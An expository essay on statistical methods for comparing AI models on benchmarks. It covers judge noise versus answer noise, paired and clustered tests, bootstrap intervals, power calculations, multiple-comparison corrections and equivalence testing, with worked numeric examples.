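*Look Before You Commit* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a small data set from November 2026 that shows how the tests differ. The paper concerns multimodal diffusion models, which predict many words of an answer in parallel and finalize some of them at each step. Its method compares the model's predictions with and without access to the image, and uses the result to decide which words to finalize and when. To see which part of the method matters, the researchers tested a "zero-gain" variant that ignores this comparison and a "timing-only" variant that uses it to decide when to finalize a word but not which word to choose.

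GPT-4o, an old judge by late 2026, scored the same answers to LLaVA-Bench's 60 questions three times.

| Variant | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-gain | 32.1 | 32.2 | 31.7 | 32.00 | 0.26 |
| Timing-only | 31.9 | 31.8 | 31.5 | 31.73 | 0.21 |

The gap is 0.27 points. By Welch's formula, its standard error is √(0.0700/3 + 0.0433/3) = 0.194, so t is 0.267/0.194, or 1.37. With 3.8 degrees of freedom, p is about 0.25. Because the variants have equal numbers of runs, Student's test gives the same t, with a p-value of 0.24. Judge noise alone could easily explain a gap this small.

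Pairing the runs by number gives a very different result. The differences are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.267 and a standard deviation of only 0.115, so t is 0.267/(0.115/√3), or 4.0. With 2 degrees of freedom, p is 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

That p-value depends on arbitrary labels. If "run 2" is only the second time someone started the judge, nothing connects run 2 of one variant with run 2 of the other. The three runs of each variant can be matched in six ways, which give p-values from 0.015 to 0.41. The most favourable matching gives differences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, so t is 8.0 and the result becomes "significant" although no score has changed.

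Pairing makes sense when the trials in a pair share something that affects both scores. Pairing by run number would make sense here if the judge scored both variants in the same session and the provider's service changed between sessions. Both variants got their lowest score in run 3, but that match would happen by chance one time in three.

Some studies create the connection deliberately. *DRIVE* (2026), a text-only study of a training method, uses the same random seed and the same order of training examples for both training runs in each pair. *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025), also text-only, compares ways of choosing the best of several candidate answers. In each of its three trials, all the methods choose from the same pool of candidates, so an unusually good pool can help all of them.

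*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026), a text-only study, found no sign that a method's errors were correlated across questions when every answer had its own seed, but they were correlated when all the questions in a trial shared one seed or the same worked examples. Two methods given the same examples in each trial might therefore do well or badly in the same trials, but sharing only a run number gives no reason to expect this.

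### What thirty runs would change

If the judge had scored the same answers thirty times, with the same means and standard deviations, the gap would still be 0.27 points on the same 60 questions. But the standard error in Welch's test would fall from 0.194 to 0.061 points, which would raise t to 4.3 and give a p-value of about 0.00006.

Hu and colleagues also report a 95% interval for the timing-only score minus the zero-gain score, from −2.47 to +2.03 points. They calculated it with a paired bootstrap, which resamples questions and keeps both variants' scores for each question together. The interval implies a standard error of about 1.15 points, six times the standard error from judge noise alone. Judge noise over three runs therefore makes up about 3% of the variance. Thirty runs would remove most of that noise variance, but the interval would narrow only from 4.50 points wide to about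 4.44.

The gap could thus be highly significant across judge runs even if its direction is uncertain across questions. Both results would be correct. The t-test would show that GPT-4o gives one variant's 60 answers a slightly higher total, and the bootstrap would show that the other variant might easily score higher on another 60 questions.

Hu and colleagues write that the observed difference "lies within judge variation". Welch's test supports this, but their interval mainly reflects the choice of questions, which is a separate reason to doubt the difference. Generating the answers again would have added no variation, because their decoder always picks the most likely word. When they reran it on another benchmark with the same software and hardware, it gave identical predictions.

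A larger gap from the same paper shows how the two kinds of uncertainty can lead to opposite conclusions. Changing one setting of the full method lowered its LLaVA-Bench score from 32.1 to 30.9. If three judge runs of each version reproduced those averages with a standard deviation of 0.25, Welch's test would give a t of 5.9 and a p-value of 0.004. But if the uncertainty from the questions were as large as in the comparison above, the gap would be only about one standard error. The full method's lead over the original decoder, whose answers had collapsed to an average of 1.8 tokens, is 19.1 points. Its bootstrap interval runs from 13.8 to 25.0, so the lead holds under either kind of uncertainty.

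### Two answer sets from one model

The variants in the LLaVA-Bench example may or may not really differ. If one model instead answered the same questions twice, producing answer sets A and B, both sets would come from the same method, so any claim that B's method is better would be false.

The running example has 218 questions. The standard deviation of a score is 0.25 when the model writes a fresh answer and 0.05 when the judge rescores the same answer. The judge scores each of two sets of answers five times, and a researcher applies Student's t-test to the ten totals.

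1. By chance, one set will contain somewhat better answers. The gap between the sets' long-run average totals has a standard deviation of 100 × √(2 × 0.25²/218), or 2.39 points.
2. Averaged over five judge runs per set, judge noise gives the gap a standard error of only 100 × √(2 × 0.05²/(218 × 5)), or 0.214 points.
3. With 8 degrees of freedom, a gap is significant if it exceeds 2.31 estimated standard errors, typically about 0.49 points.
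4. The observed gap varies by √(2.39² + 0.214²), or 2.40 points, which is 11.2 times the standard error in the test. The t statistic is therefore 11.2 times as spread out as the test assumes.
5. The test finds no difference only if an ordinary t value with 8 degrees of freedom falls within ±2.31/11.2, or ±0.21. This happens 16% of the time.

A researcher who uses a t-test across repeated runs to compare a model with itself finds a significant difference 84% of the time. The average gap is about 1.9 points, which is larger than many published gains.

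With R judge runs, the spread of the t statistic is √(1 + Rσ_a²/σ_j²) times what the test assumes, where σ_a is the standard deviation due to the answers and σ_j is the standard deviation due to the judge. Here σ_a is five times σ_j, so the factor is √(1 + 25R). It grows with more runs, so the false positive rate rises towards 100%.

| Judge runs per answer set | Chance of a "significant" difference |
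|---|---|
| 3 | 77% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 30 | 94% |
| 100 | 97% |

The test is working correctly, because the two sets of answers almost certainly do have different long-run averages under this judge, and more runs make the difference easier to detect. The mistake is to attribute the difference to a method. A noisier judge reduces the problem only slightly. With the standard deviation of 0.09 per answer that MM-Vet's 2023 figures imply, the rate for five runs would still be about 72%.

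Real evaluations show the same pattern. In the illusion test by Hou and colleagues, the judge always agreed with a fixed rule, so rescoring o3's answers would probably have reproduced its lowest and highest totals, 30.8% and 40.2%, almost exactly. A t-test across judge runs would then have found the difference between these totals highly significant, even though both came from o3.

*ModalSearcher* (November 2026), a paper on multimodal models that search the web, measured both kinds of variation for three systems on four benchmarks. Each system answered every benchmark five times, and GPT-4o also scored one fixed set of answers five times. The variance across repeated answers was 1.9 to 46 times the variance across repeated scorings, with a median of about 17. The repeated answers varied because of changes in search results as well as in what the model wrote, so the ratio may be smaller for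 ordinary questions about images.

The 95% intervals in *ModalSearcher* show that judge runs can be misleading about a model's average. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 13.5% over the five answer runs, with an interval from 11.2% to 15.8%. Five judge runs on a single set of its answers gave an interval from 16.1% to 16.8%, which doesn't overlap with the first. In 10 of the 12 combinations of system and benchmark, the interval from judge runs excluded the average from answer runs. *ModalSearcher* describes the repeated judging as a measure of repeatability, not of correctness.

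### Repeated scores are not new questions

A related mistake is to put every repeated score into one test as if each came from a new question. In the running example, 218 questions and five judge runs give 1,090 scores for each method. A test that treats these scores as independent gives the gap a standard error of 1.25 points. The correct value is 2.76, because all five runs score the same answers to the same questions.

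Kübler and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which every rerun gives the same result. Suppose B beats A on 12 questions and loses on 8. If each method were equally likely to win each question, B would win at least 12 about 25% of the time, so the one-sided p-value is about 0.25. If a researcher runs the evaluation ten times with identical results and counts 120 wins and 80 losses, the p-value drops to 0.003, even though the repeats add no information. More repeats can make it arbitrarily small.

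Their remedy is to average each method's scores on a question before testing, which leaves one value per question and method. The extra runs still make each value less noisy, but they no longer increase the sample size.

Psychologists who study language models face a similar problem. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), repeated replies to one prompt may be independent draws from the model, but they are not independent in the same way as answers from different people. Treating each reply as a new participant makes the sample look larger and the confidence intervals narrower than they should be. Replies from one model can therefore be independent observations for a claim about that model, but together they are only one case for a claim about models in general.

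### What each kind of trial supports

A t-test across trials supports a claim about averages over whatever the trials redraw. Everything else remains a condition of the claim.

| Redrawn in each trial | The same in every trial | Claim that a significant result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Judge scores | Answers, trained models, questions | This judge gives these exact answers from B a higher average score than these exact answers from A. |
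| Answers and judge scores | Trained models, questions | Model B's answers to these questions get a higher average score from this judge than model A's. |
| Training, answers and judge scores | Questions | Training method B produces models that score higher on average on these questions under this judge. |
| Questions, answers and judge scores | Trained models | Model B scores higher on average than model A on questions of this kind under this judge. |
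| Training, questions, answers and judge scores | Judge model and prompt | Training method B produces models that score higher on average on questions of this kind under this judge. |

All the trials use the same judge, so each claim in the table applies only to that judge. Running more trials doesn't remove the judge's biases, so none of these tests shows that B's answers are better. Using a different judge model for each trial would extend the claims to other judges of the kind sampled.

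In the thought experiment, the problem goes away if the model writes a new set of answers for each of the five trials. The t-test then accounts for answer noise and finds a false difference only about 5% of the time. But the false positive rate is still too high for a claim about questions in general. Suppose two methods are equally good over all possible questions, but their true difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.20, as in the running example. One method will then have a small advantage on the benchmark's 218 questions by chance. A t-test finds a significant difference about 19% of the time with five new sets of answers per method, and more than half the time with thirty.

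Few benchmarks have enough questions to draw a new sample for each trial. Researchers can instead use one set of questions and treat each question as the unit of the test.

The same reasoning applies to training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a text-only study of reinforcement learning, treats each training seed as one replicate because evaluating on 200 questions doesn't provide 200 independent training runs.

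### When rerunning the judge is enough

A t-test across judge runs is the right choice for a claim about fixed answers. Suppose two teams submit answer files to a competition with a fixed judge, prompt and set of questions, and the file with the higher average score wins. Judge noise is the only uncertainty that matters, because the result doesn't depend on how either model would answer if run again. The same is true when a developer wants to know whether a new judge prompt changes the scores for a fixed set of answers.

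The test is also an easy first screen for broader claims. It needs no new questions, answers or training, and five runs over two sets of 218 answers take 2,180 judge calls. Broader claims face other sources of uncertainty besides judge noise, so if judge noise alone could explain the gap, the data can't establish them. A researcher can then stop, or collect better data before announcing a gain. With only a few runs, a nonsignificant result doesn't show that the methods are equal.

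The screen is the easiest check for a gap to pass. It tests the gap only against judge noise, which is 3% of the variance in the running example, so nearly all the uncertainty remains unexamined. The same caution applies to small spreads reported without a test. *Agent-X* (2025), a benchmark for multimodal agents, found that two models' scores varied by less than 0.02% over three evaluation runs and concluded that its pipeline was stable. That conclusion is reasonable for the pipeline, but it doesn't extend to small differences between models.

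### The trouble with three to five trials

Even when the trials redraw the right things, a handful of them gives a poor estimate of the spread. If totals follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 6 times the estimate from three trials. With five trials, it runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The t distribution allows for this uncertainty, but only if the totals are close to normally distributed, and three totals are too few to check this.

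With small samples, the test also often misses real gains. Suppose model B is truly 1.5 points better than model A on the running example's questions, and each model answers them five times, with one judge run per set of answers. The standard error of the gap is 1.09 points. An observed gap must typically exceed 2.5 points to be significant, so the test detects the gain only about 23% of the time. When it does, the measured gain is usually much larger than the true one, because smaller estimates rarely pass the threshold. Readers who see only significant results will therefore overestimate how much new methods help.

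The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which doesn't assume a normal distribution, makes the shortage of data clear. It uses the direction of each paired difference and the ranking of the differences by size. If one method wins every pair, the one-sided p-value is 1/2ⁿ for n pairs. With three pairs that is 0.125, so no result can reach the 5% threshold. With five pairs it is 0.031, or 0.063 for a two-sided test.

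Rates estimated from a few runs are equally uncertain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* calculates that an event that never occurs in eight independent training runs could still have a true probability as high as 37%. *LookBack* (2026), which tests a way to choose among a multimodal model's candidate answers, reports only means and standard deviations because it has only three seeds. This is a weaker claim than a p-value would be, but readers can see how little data supports it.

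### What published t-tests repeated

Multimodal papers use t-tests across trials. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared *InEx*, a system in which several AI agents check a model's answer for invented details, with three other methods over 20 runs with different seeds. They tested significance on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object appears in an image and needs no judge because the answers are yes or no. *InEx* averaged 88.73% and the best competing method 84.14%, with standard deviations of 0.33 and 0.62 points. Paired one-sided t-tests gave p-values from about 10⁻²⁴ to 10⁻³⁷.

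The trained model and the questions stayed the same, so the variation between runs came mainly from resampling the answers and from random choices inside the methods. The 4.6-point gap is far larger than this variation, which is strong evidence that *InEx* does better on these POPE questions. The exact p-values mean little, because 20 runs can't confirm that the differences follow a normal distribution that far into the tails. The Wilcoxon p-value against every competitor was 9.54 × 10⁻⁷, or 1/2²⁰, which is the lowest possible value for 20 pairs, so *InEx* scored higher than each competitor in every run.

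The paper also reports gains on benchmarks with free-text answers, but its significance test doesn't cover them. On LLaVA-Bench, *InEx* raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score to 66.5. One table gives the unmodified model's score as 63.4 and another as 64.8, so the gain is either 3.1 or 1.7 points. The p-value of 10⁻³⁷ comes from yes-or-no questions, so it provides no evidence about which gain is closer to the truth.

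*Script* (2025) uses the same design to test a method that speeds up multimodal models by discarding part of the image data. It reports 20 runs with different seeds on MME, another benchmark of yes-or-no questions, and the paired t-tests give p-values as low as 10⁻⁴³. The Wilcoxon p-values are again the lowest possible for 20 pairs.

Other studies repeat the training. *In-Context VLA* (2026) retrained three robot-control models with three seeds each. The seeds changed the order of the training data, the starting values of new parts of the network and the starting conditions of the test tasks. Welch's t-test comparing the average success rates of the two best methods gave a p-value below 0.01. Unlike repeated runs of one trained model, this result supports a claim about the training method, but three seeds leave the size of the advantage uncertain. The study measured task success, so its results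 include no judge noise or judge bias.

In *DRIVE*, five matched training runs gave average gains of 1.43 to 1.68 points over the strongest competitor for each of three models. All three 95% intervals excluded zero.

A t-test can also be used when only one of the two methods has repeated runs. *RealGuard* (2026), a text-only study of safety filters, trained its smallest model three times and compared the results with a single published score for an earlier filter. The average gain was 1.21 points, with a p-value of 0.006 before correction for multiple tests. As the paper states, this test treats the earlier filter's score as a fixed number, so it supports a claim that the new training method beats that particular filter. If the earlier score came from one run of a training method whose scores vary equally across runs, a comparison of the two training methods would have twice the standard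 error and a p-value of about 0.024.

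## Testing a gain across questions

Most claims about a method concern questions of a certain kind, not only those in the benchmark. To test such a claim, researchers treat each question as one observation and compare the average gain with how much the gain varies from question to question. Few papers do so. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

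### The calculation on eight questions

Suppose methods A and B have answered the same questions, perhaps several times each. The recommended procedure has five steps:

1. For each method, average the scores on each question, first over judge runs of the same answer and then over answers. This leaves one score per question and method.
2. On each question, subtract A's score from B's.
3. Average these differences. The result, m_d, is the gain.
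4. Compute the standard deviation of the differences, s_d, and divide it by √N, where N is the number of questions. The result is the standard error of the gain.
5. Report the gain with its 95% interval, m_d ± t* × s_d/√N. The multiplier t* comes from the t distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom. It is 1.97 for 218 questions and 2.36 for eight.

In the invented example below, each method answered eight questions twice, and the judge scored each answer once.

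| Question | A's scores | A's mean | B's scores | B's mean | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| 5 | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0, 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 6 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 7 | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
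| 8 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The differences add up to 0.8, so the gain is 0.10, or 10 points on a 100-point scale. Their standard deviation is 0.185, which gives a standard error of 0.185/√8 = 0.065, or 6.5 points. The 95% interval is 10 ± 15.5 points, from −5.5 to 25.5. Ignoring the pairing and comparing the two columns of means as separate samples would have given a standard error of 17.2 points.

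The standard error from step 4 includes question noise, answer noise and judge noise, because all three increase the spread of the differences. Researchers therefore don't have to estimate each one separately, but they still need to consider judge bias and random variation between training runs, which the standard error leaves out.

The interval also treats the questions as a random sample from a larger population. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes this population as hypothetical and unseen. People choose benchmark questions deliberately, so the result extends at most to similar questions.

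*VisConf* (2026) applies the procedure to multimodal models. It proposes a way to choose the best of several candidate answers and tests it on 4,230 questions. When each method chose among eight candidates, the researchers averaged its accuracy on each question over 100 sets of candidates. The proposed method's gain over a competing method based on *LookBack* was 0.47 points, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.59. When the methods chose among all 32 candidates, there was only one set, so the researchers could not average over sets. The gain was similar, at 0.56 points, but the interval was more than twice as wide, from 0.24 to 0.87.

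### Four tests for paired scores

The paired t-test uses the same formula as the paired test across judge runs, but each pair is now a question. For the eight questions, t is 0.10/0.065, or 1.53, and with 7 degrees of freedom the two-sided p-value is 0.17. The test suits graded scores on benchmarks with at least a few dozen questions. The p-value is below 0.05 exactly when the 95% interval from step 5 excludes zero.

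A paired bootstrap, which Hu and colleagues used on LLaVA-Bench, redraws the eight questions thousands of times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the resulting gains. Here that range is −1.3 to 22.5 points, about a quarter narrower than the t interval and too narrow for so few questions.

The bootstrap is most useful when the result isn't a simple average of differences. LLaVA-Bench's relative score, for example, is a ratio of two means, so each draw requires recomputing the whole ratio for both methods. *RAVEN-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about aerial video, does this for every quantity it derives from other scores.

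A permutation test calculates how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear if the labels "A" and "B" were meaningless. Swapping the labels on a question reverses the sign of its difference. Six of the eight differences are not zero, so there are 2⁶, or 64, possible patterns of signs. Sixteen of them produce a gap of at least 10 points in either direction, so the p-value is 16/64, or 0.25. For larger benchmarks, software tries a random sample of the patterns. The test doesn't require normally distributed differences, which makes it attractive for small sets of questions, but it assumes that positive and negative differences of the same size would be equally likely if the methods were equally good.

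McNemar's test, which Yang and colleagues used to compare judge versions, suits scores that are either right or wrong. Suppose methods A and B answer the same 218 questions, with only B right on 25 and only A right on 15. B's gain is 10 questions, or 4.6 percentage points. The test uses only the 40 questions on which the methods differ. If each of those were equally likely to favor either method, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.15, which is the exact p-value. The exact test is somewhat too cautious because it can produce only certain p-values. The mid-p version, a common variant, gives the observed split half weight and yields 0.12.

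The choice of test can decide whether a result near the threshold counts as significant. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared two text models on 10,042 questions from the benchmark HellaSwag and found a gap of 0.46 points. The approximate version of McNemar's test gave p = 0.049, the exact version gave 0.054, and a paired bootstrap interval included zero. The evidence is nearly the same in all three cases, so researchers should choose the test before they see the scores and give little weight to whether a p-value falls just above or just below 0.05.

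### Can researchers average coarse scores?

On a scale from 1 to 5, the difference between two single scores can take only nine values, so it can't follow a normal distribution. The t-test can still work because it requires only the mean difference to be roughly normal. By the central limit theorem, the mean of many independent differences is approximately normal.

In simulations of scores from 1 to 5 on 20 to 100 questions, Arawjo found that the paired t-test gave false positives 4.7% of the time on average, close to the intended 5%, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test 4.1%. The t-test detected real differences in 49% of cases, slightly more often than the Wilcoxon test at 47%. A permutation test gave false positives 2.7% of the time and detected real differences in 43% of cases.

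A valid test of the mean score is useful only if the mean is a good measure of answer quality. Averaging treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Suppose B raises ten answers from 4 to 5 and lowers ten others from 2 to 1. The average gain is zero, but if a score of 1 means a useless answer and a 2 a usable one, people may well prefer A. The p-value would be correct for the mean score but would not reflect this loss.

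Ordinal regression avoids the assumption of equal steps by using only the order of the scores. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of explanations written by language models, uses it for confidence ratings from 1 to 5. The survey *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) describes earlier work reporting that treating ordered ratings as evenly spaced numbers can also make real differences harder to detect. The t-test is suitable for comparing benchmark totals because it compares averages, and the totals are themselves averages. Reporting how many answers received each score also helps.

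### Several questions about one image

Questions about the same image are often not independent. If method B misreads a chart, it may lose on all four questions about that chart, and those losses are closer to one piece of evidence than four. A group of related questions like this is called a cluster.

Miller gives a standard error that allows for this. With d_i for the difference on question i and m_d for the mean difference,

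SE = (1/N) × √( Σ over clusters of [Σ of (d_i − m_d) within the cluster]² ).

If the score differences for questions about the same image tend to be high or low together, their deviations add up before the formula squares them, so the standard error grows.

In the example, suppose questions 1 and 2 concern one image, questions 3 and 4 a second, and so on. The deviations from the mean of 0.10 add up to 0.5 for the first image (0.2 + 0.3), 0.1 for the second (0.1 + 0.0), −0.4 for the third (−0.2 − 0.2) and −0.2 for the fourth (−0.1 − 0.1). The squares of these sums total 0.46, so the standard error is √0.46/8 = 0.085, or 8.5 points instead of 6.5.

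With only four images, even a standard error of 8.5 points is too low. Because every image has two questions, a researcher can instead average the differences within each image, which gives 0.35, 0.15, −0.10 and 0.00. Applying the ordinary procedure to these four averages gives a standard error of 9.8 points and, with 3 degrees of freedom, a 95% interval from −21 to 41 points.

The effect of clustering depends on how many questions share an image and how strongly their differences are correlated. The formula for the value of a panel of judges applies here too. Suppose a benchmark has 12 questions on each of 100 videos, and the differences on the same video have a correlation of 0.1. The 1,200 questions give as much information as 1,200/(1 + 11 × 0.1), or about 571, independent ones, and the standard error is 1.45 times what the simple formula gives. MM-Vet is hardly affected, since its 218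 questions use 200 images. LLaVA-Bench has 60 questions about only 24 images, so clustering could matter more.

The measured effect of clustering varies widely. On DROP, a text benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error of a model's score was 3.05 times the simple one. On another reading test, it was 1.10 times the simple one. The effect on a gain between methods may be smaller, because a difficult passage lowers both methods' scores. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a text-only comparison of models, clustering widened the confidence intervals by 11% to 27% without changing the ranking. Clustering changed more in Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro, a large text benchmark. Of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten, the benchmark was too small to separate four before he grouped the questions by subject and six afterwards.

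A bootstrap can handle clusters by drawing whole images instead of single questions. *RAVEN-Bench* draws pairs of videos and keeps all 12 questions about each pair. *SPARC* (2026), which matches images with text, draws images together with all their captions and altered copies. It uses custom code for the grouping because the standard bootstrap function in the Python library SciPy doesn't detect which records belong to the same image. *evalci* (2026), another Python library, offers paired and clustered analyses for language model evaluations.

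### Small benchmarks

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested confidence intervals that rely on the central limit theorem. They simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 right-or-wrong questions and checked how often each interval contained the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The rate was lower on smaller benchmarks, and bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%.

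The problem is most obvious when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. If a model gets all 20 questions right, its scores don't vary, so the usual formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%. The bootstrap gives the same result because every draw contains only right answers. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, runs from 84% to 100%. A simple Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every accuracy as equally plausible, gives almost the same range. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson or the Bayesian interval for a single model, and Bayesian methods for comparisons.

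The interval for a gain can fail in the same way. If methods A and B get the same questions right and the same questions wrong in a set of 20, every difference is zero and the usual interval has no width. The Bonett–Price interval avoids this by adding one imaginary question that only A gets right and one that only B gets right. Here it runs from about −13 to 13 points.

In Arawjo's simulations, the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues propose for paired comparisons. For right-or-wrong scores on fewer than 100 questions, Arawjo recommends Bonett–Price together with the mid-p version of McNemar's test. For graded scores, he recommends the Wilcoxon test, partly because it is slightly more conservative on small samples. His software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 questions, so the eight-question example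 only illustrates the arithmetic.

He also advises strongly against bootstrap intervals on fewer than 100 questions, but the evidence depends on the kind of score. For gains on simulated right-or-wrong questions, nominal 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true gain only 63% of the time with 15 questions and 89% with 100. Many of these simulations were extreme cases in which nearly all the disagreements favoured one method. With answers drawn from real text benchmarks, the intervals contained the true gain 83% of the time with 15 questions and 95.5% with 100. For simulated scores from 1 to 5, the figures were 91% and 95%. The warning matters most for small right-or-wrong benchmarks and little for graded scores on 200 questions.

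These methods only fix how sampling error is calculated. Arawjo warns that a test on raw judge scores can still produce false findings when the judge is biased, and that correcting for this bias requires human labels.

### A model with questions, answers and judges

The five-step procedure works best when the data are balanced, with the same number of answers and judge runs for every question. A mixed-effects model can handle less regular data and several judges at once. For a score on question i from judge j, one version is

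s = μ + βx + u_i + v_i x + a + g_j + h_j x + e,

where x is 0 for method A and 1 for method B. The terms have the following meanings:

- μ is A's average score and β is B's gain, which the researcher wants to know.
- u_i is how easy question i is, and v_i is how much more or less it favours B than the average question does.
- a is how good this particular answer is compared with the method's usual answer to the question.
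- g_j is judge j's leniency, and h_j is the extra credit or penalty that this judge gives B.
- e is the remaining variation, including judge noise.

The quantities μ and β are fixed effects, single numbers that the software estimates directly. The others are random effects, which the model treats as draws from normal distributions, estimating how widely each varies. With one judge and balanced data, the judge terms drop out, and the model gives the same gain and standard error as the five steps.

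*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the US standards agency, recommends statistical models of this kind for benchmark results. It shows that they can also be used to estimate how difficult each question is and where the variation comes from. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), a text-only study, used a similar statistical model and found that differences between the items being scored made up only 34.4% of the variation in scores from several language models. The rest came from differences between the language models and in how each one scored particular items.

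Most studies have only two or three judges, so the spread between judges is hard to estimate. With three judges, even thousands of questions provide only three values of h_j, which give as rough an estimate of the spread as three trials do. With two judges, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.4 to 32 times the estimate. If the judges happen to agree, the software may even estimate the variance as zero, and the standard error then includes no uncertainty from the choice of judge.

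Suppose three judges put B ahead by 1, 2 and 3 points, and each has scored so many questions that the choice of judge is the only significant source of noise. The average gain is 2 points with a standard error of 0.58, so t is 3.46. With 2 degrees of freedom the p-value is 0.07, so the results don't establish that judges in general would favour B, even though all three did.

Messing treats questions and prompt wordings as random effects but judges as fixed, because researchers usually choose their judges deliberately and don't try to generalise to all possible judges. With two or three judges, treating them as fixed is more honest. The researcher reports the gain under each judge, with an interval that accounts for variation across questions and answers, and limits the claim to those judges.

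### The smallest gain a benchmark can detect

Researchers can estimate before an evaluation how large a gain must be for them to detect it. With a 5% threshold, an observed gain is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. That is not the same as a gain that the test will usually detect. If the true gain is exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance pushes the observed gain below the threshold about half the time. To detect a true gain 80% of the time, known as 80% power, it has to be larger:

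smallest detectable gain = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error.

For the running example of 218 questions, the results are as follows:

| Answers per question | Standard error | Observed gain needed for significance | True gain detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.79 points | 5.5 points | 7.8 points |
| 5 | 1.74 points | 3.4 points | 4.9 points |

The 1.5-point gap between scores of 30.0 and 31.5 is far below all of these limits. If B's true gain were that size, a test with one answer per question would detect it 8% of the time, and a test with five answers per question would detect it 14% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 5,900 questions with one answer each, or 2,300 with five.

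If B's true gain is 1.5 points, any significant result in its favour would also overstate that gain, by a factor of at least 3.6 with one answer per question.

Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new benchmarks. In his example, detecting a gain of 3 points takes 969 questions even without answer noise. Many evaluations are much smaller. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that most experiments with human ratings at a major language technology conference used no more than 100 items. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026), the main comparison uses 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, with paired bootstrap intervals and McNemar's test. By Wang's rule of thumb, the difference between two similar models that each get half of 100 questions right has a standard error of about 5 points, so a gap on one benchmark would have to reach about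 10 points to be distinguishable from noise.

Power calculations should use the variance of the paired differences. Kotawala found that formulas for unpaired comparisons typically give about twice as many questions as necessary. A popular shortcut gives too few. It multiplies the number of questions from a standard unpaired calculator by one minus the correlation between the models. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, this gives 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028, because the calculator's result includes the variation in only one model's scores.

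### Best runs and many variants

All these calculations assume that the researchers chose what to report before seeing the results. Suppose a team instead evaluates its own method five times, with new answers each time, and reports the best run. In the running example, a method's total varies between such runs with a standard deviation of 1.73 points. The best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the team's method would beat an equally good baseline that ran once by about 2.0 points on average. With ten runs, the advantage is about 2.7 points. If the answers stay the same and only the judging is repeated, picking the best of five runs adds only about 0.4 points.

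Averaging all the runs removes this advantage. If the team needs a single trained model, it can choose one using a separate set of questions and use the benchmark only for the final comparison.

Testing many variants of a method also raises the chance of a false positive. If a team compares 20 variants with a baseline and none is really different, independent tests at the 5% threshold have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one false positive. The tests usually aren't independent, because all the variants share a baseline and a set of questions, but on average one in 20 will still look significant.

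Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%:

1. Put the m p-values in order from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to 0.05.
3. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. Only the results before it are significant.

Suppose four variants have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.20, and their respective limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two variants pass, but the third doesn't, although 0.030 would have been significant if it were the only variant tested. The simpler Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.0125, so only the first variant would pass.

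Newer corrections use the correlation between tests. With at least 30 questions, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf method, which resamples all the variants together. In his simulations with continuous scores, this method detected that the best variant differed from all the others 41.5% of the time, compared with 40.5% for Holm's method. The benefit is so small that Holm's correction, which anyone can calculate by hand, is usually good enough. Either method works only if it includes every variant the team tried, even those left out of the paper.

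### Testing for equality

A non-significant difference does not by itself show that two methods perform equally well, although papers sometimes report it that way, for example when a faster model replaces a slower one. In the running example with one answer per question, the gain of 1.5 points has a p-value of 0.59, but its 95% interval runs from −4.0 to 7.0 points, so the data are compatible with a serious loss, no difference or a large improvement. A smaller benchmark would make a non-significant result more likely while providing less evidence of equality.

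An equivalence test starts from the assumption that two methods differ by an important amount, and the data must show otherwise. Before seeing the scores, the researchers choose the largest difference they would consider unimportant, for example 2 points in either direction. They may then call the methods equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for the gain lies within those bounds. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, one for each bound, each at the 5% level.

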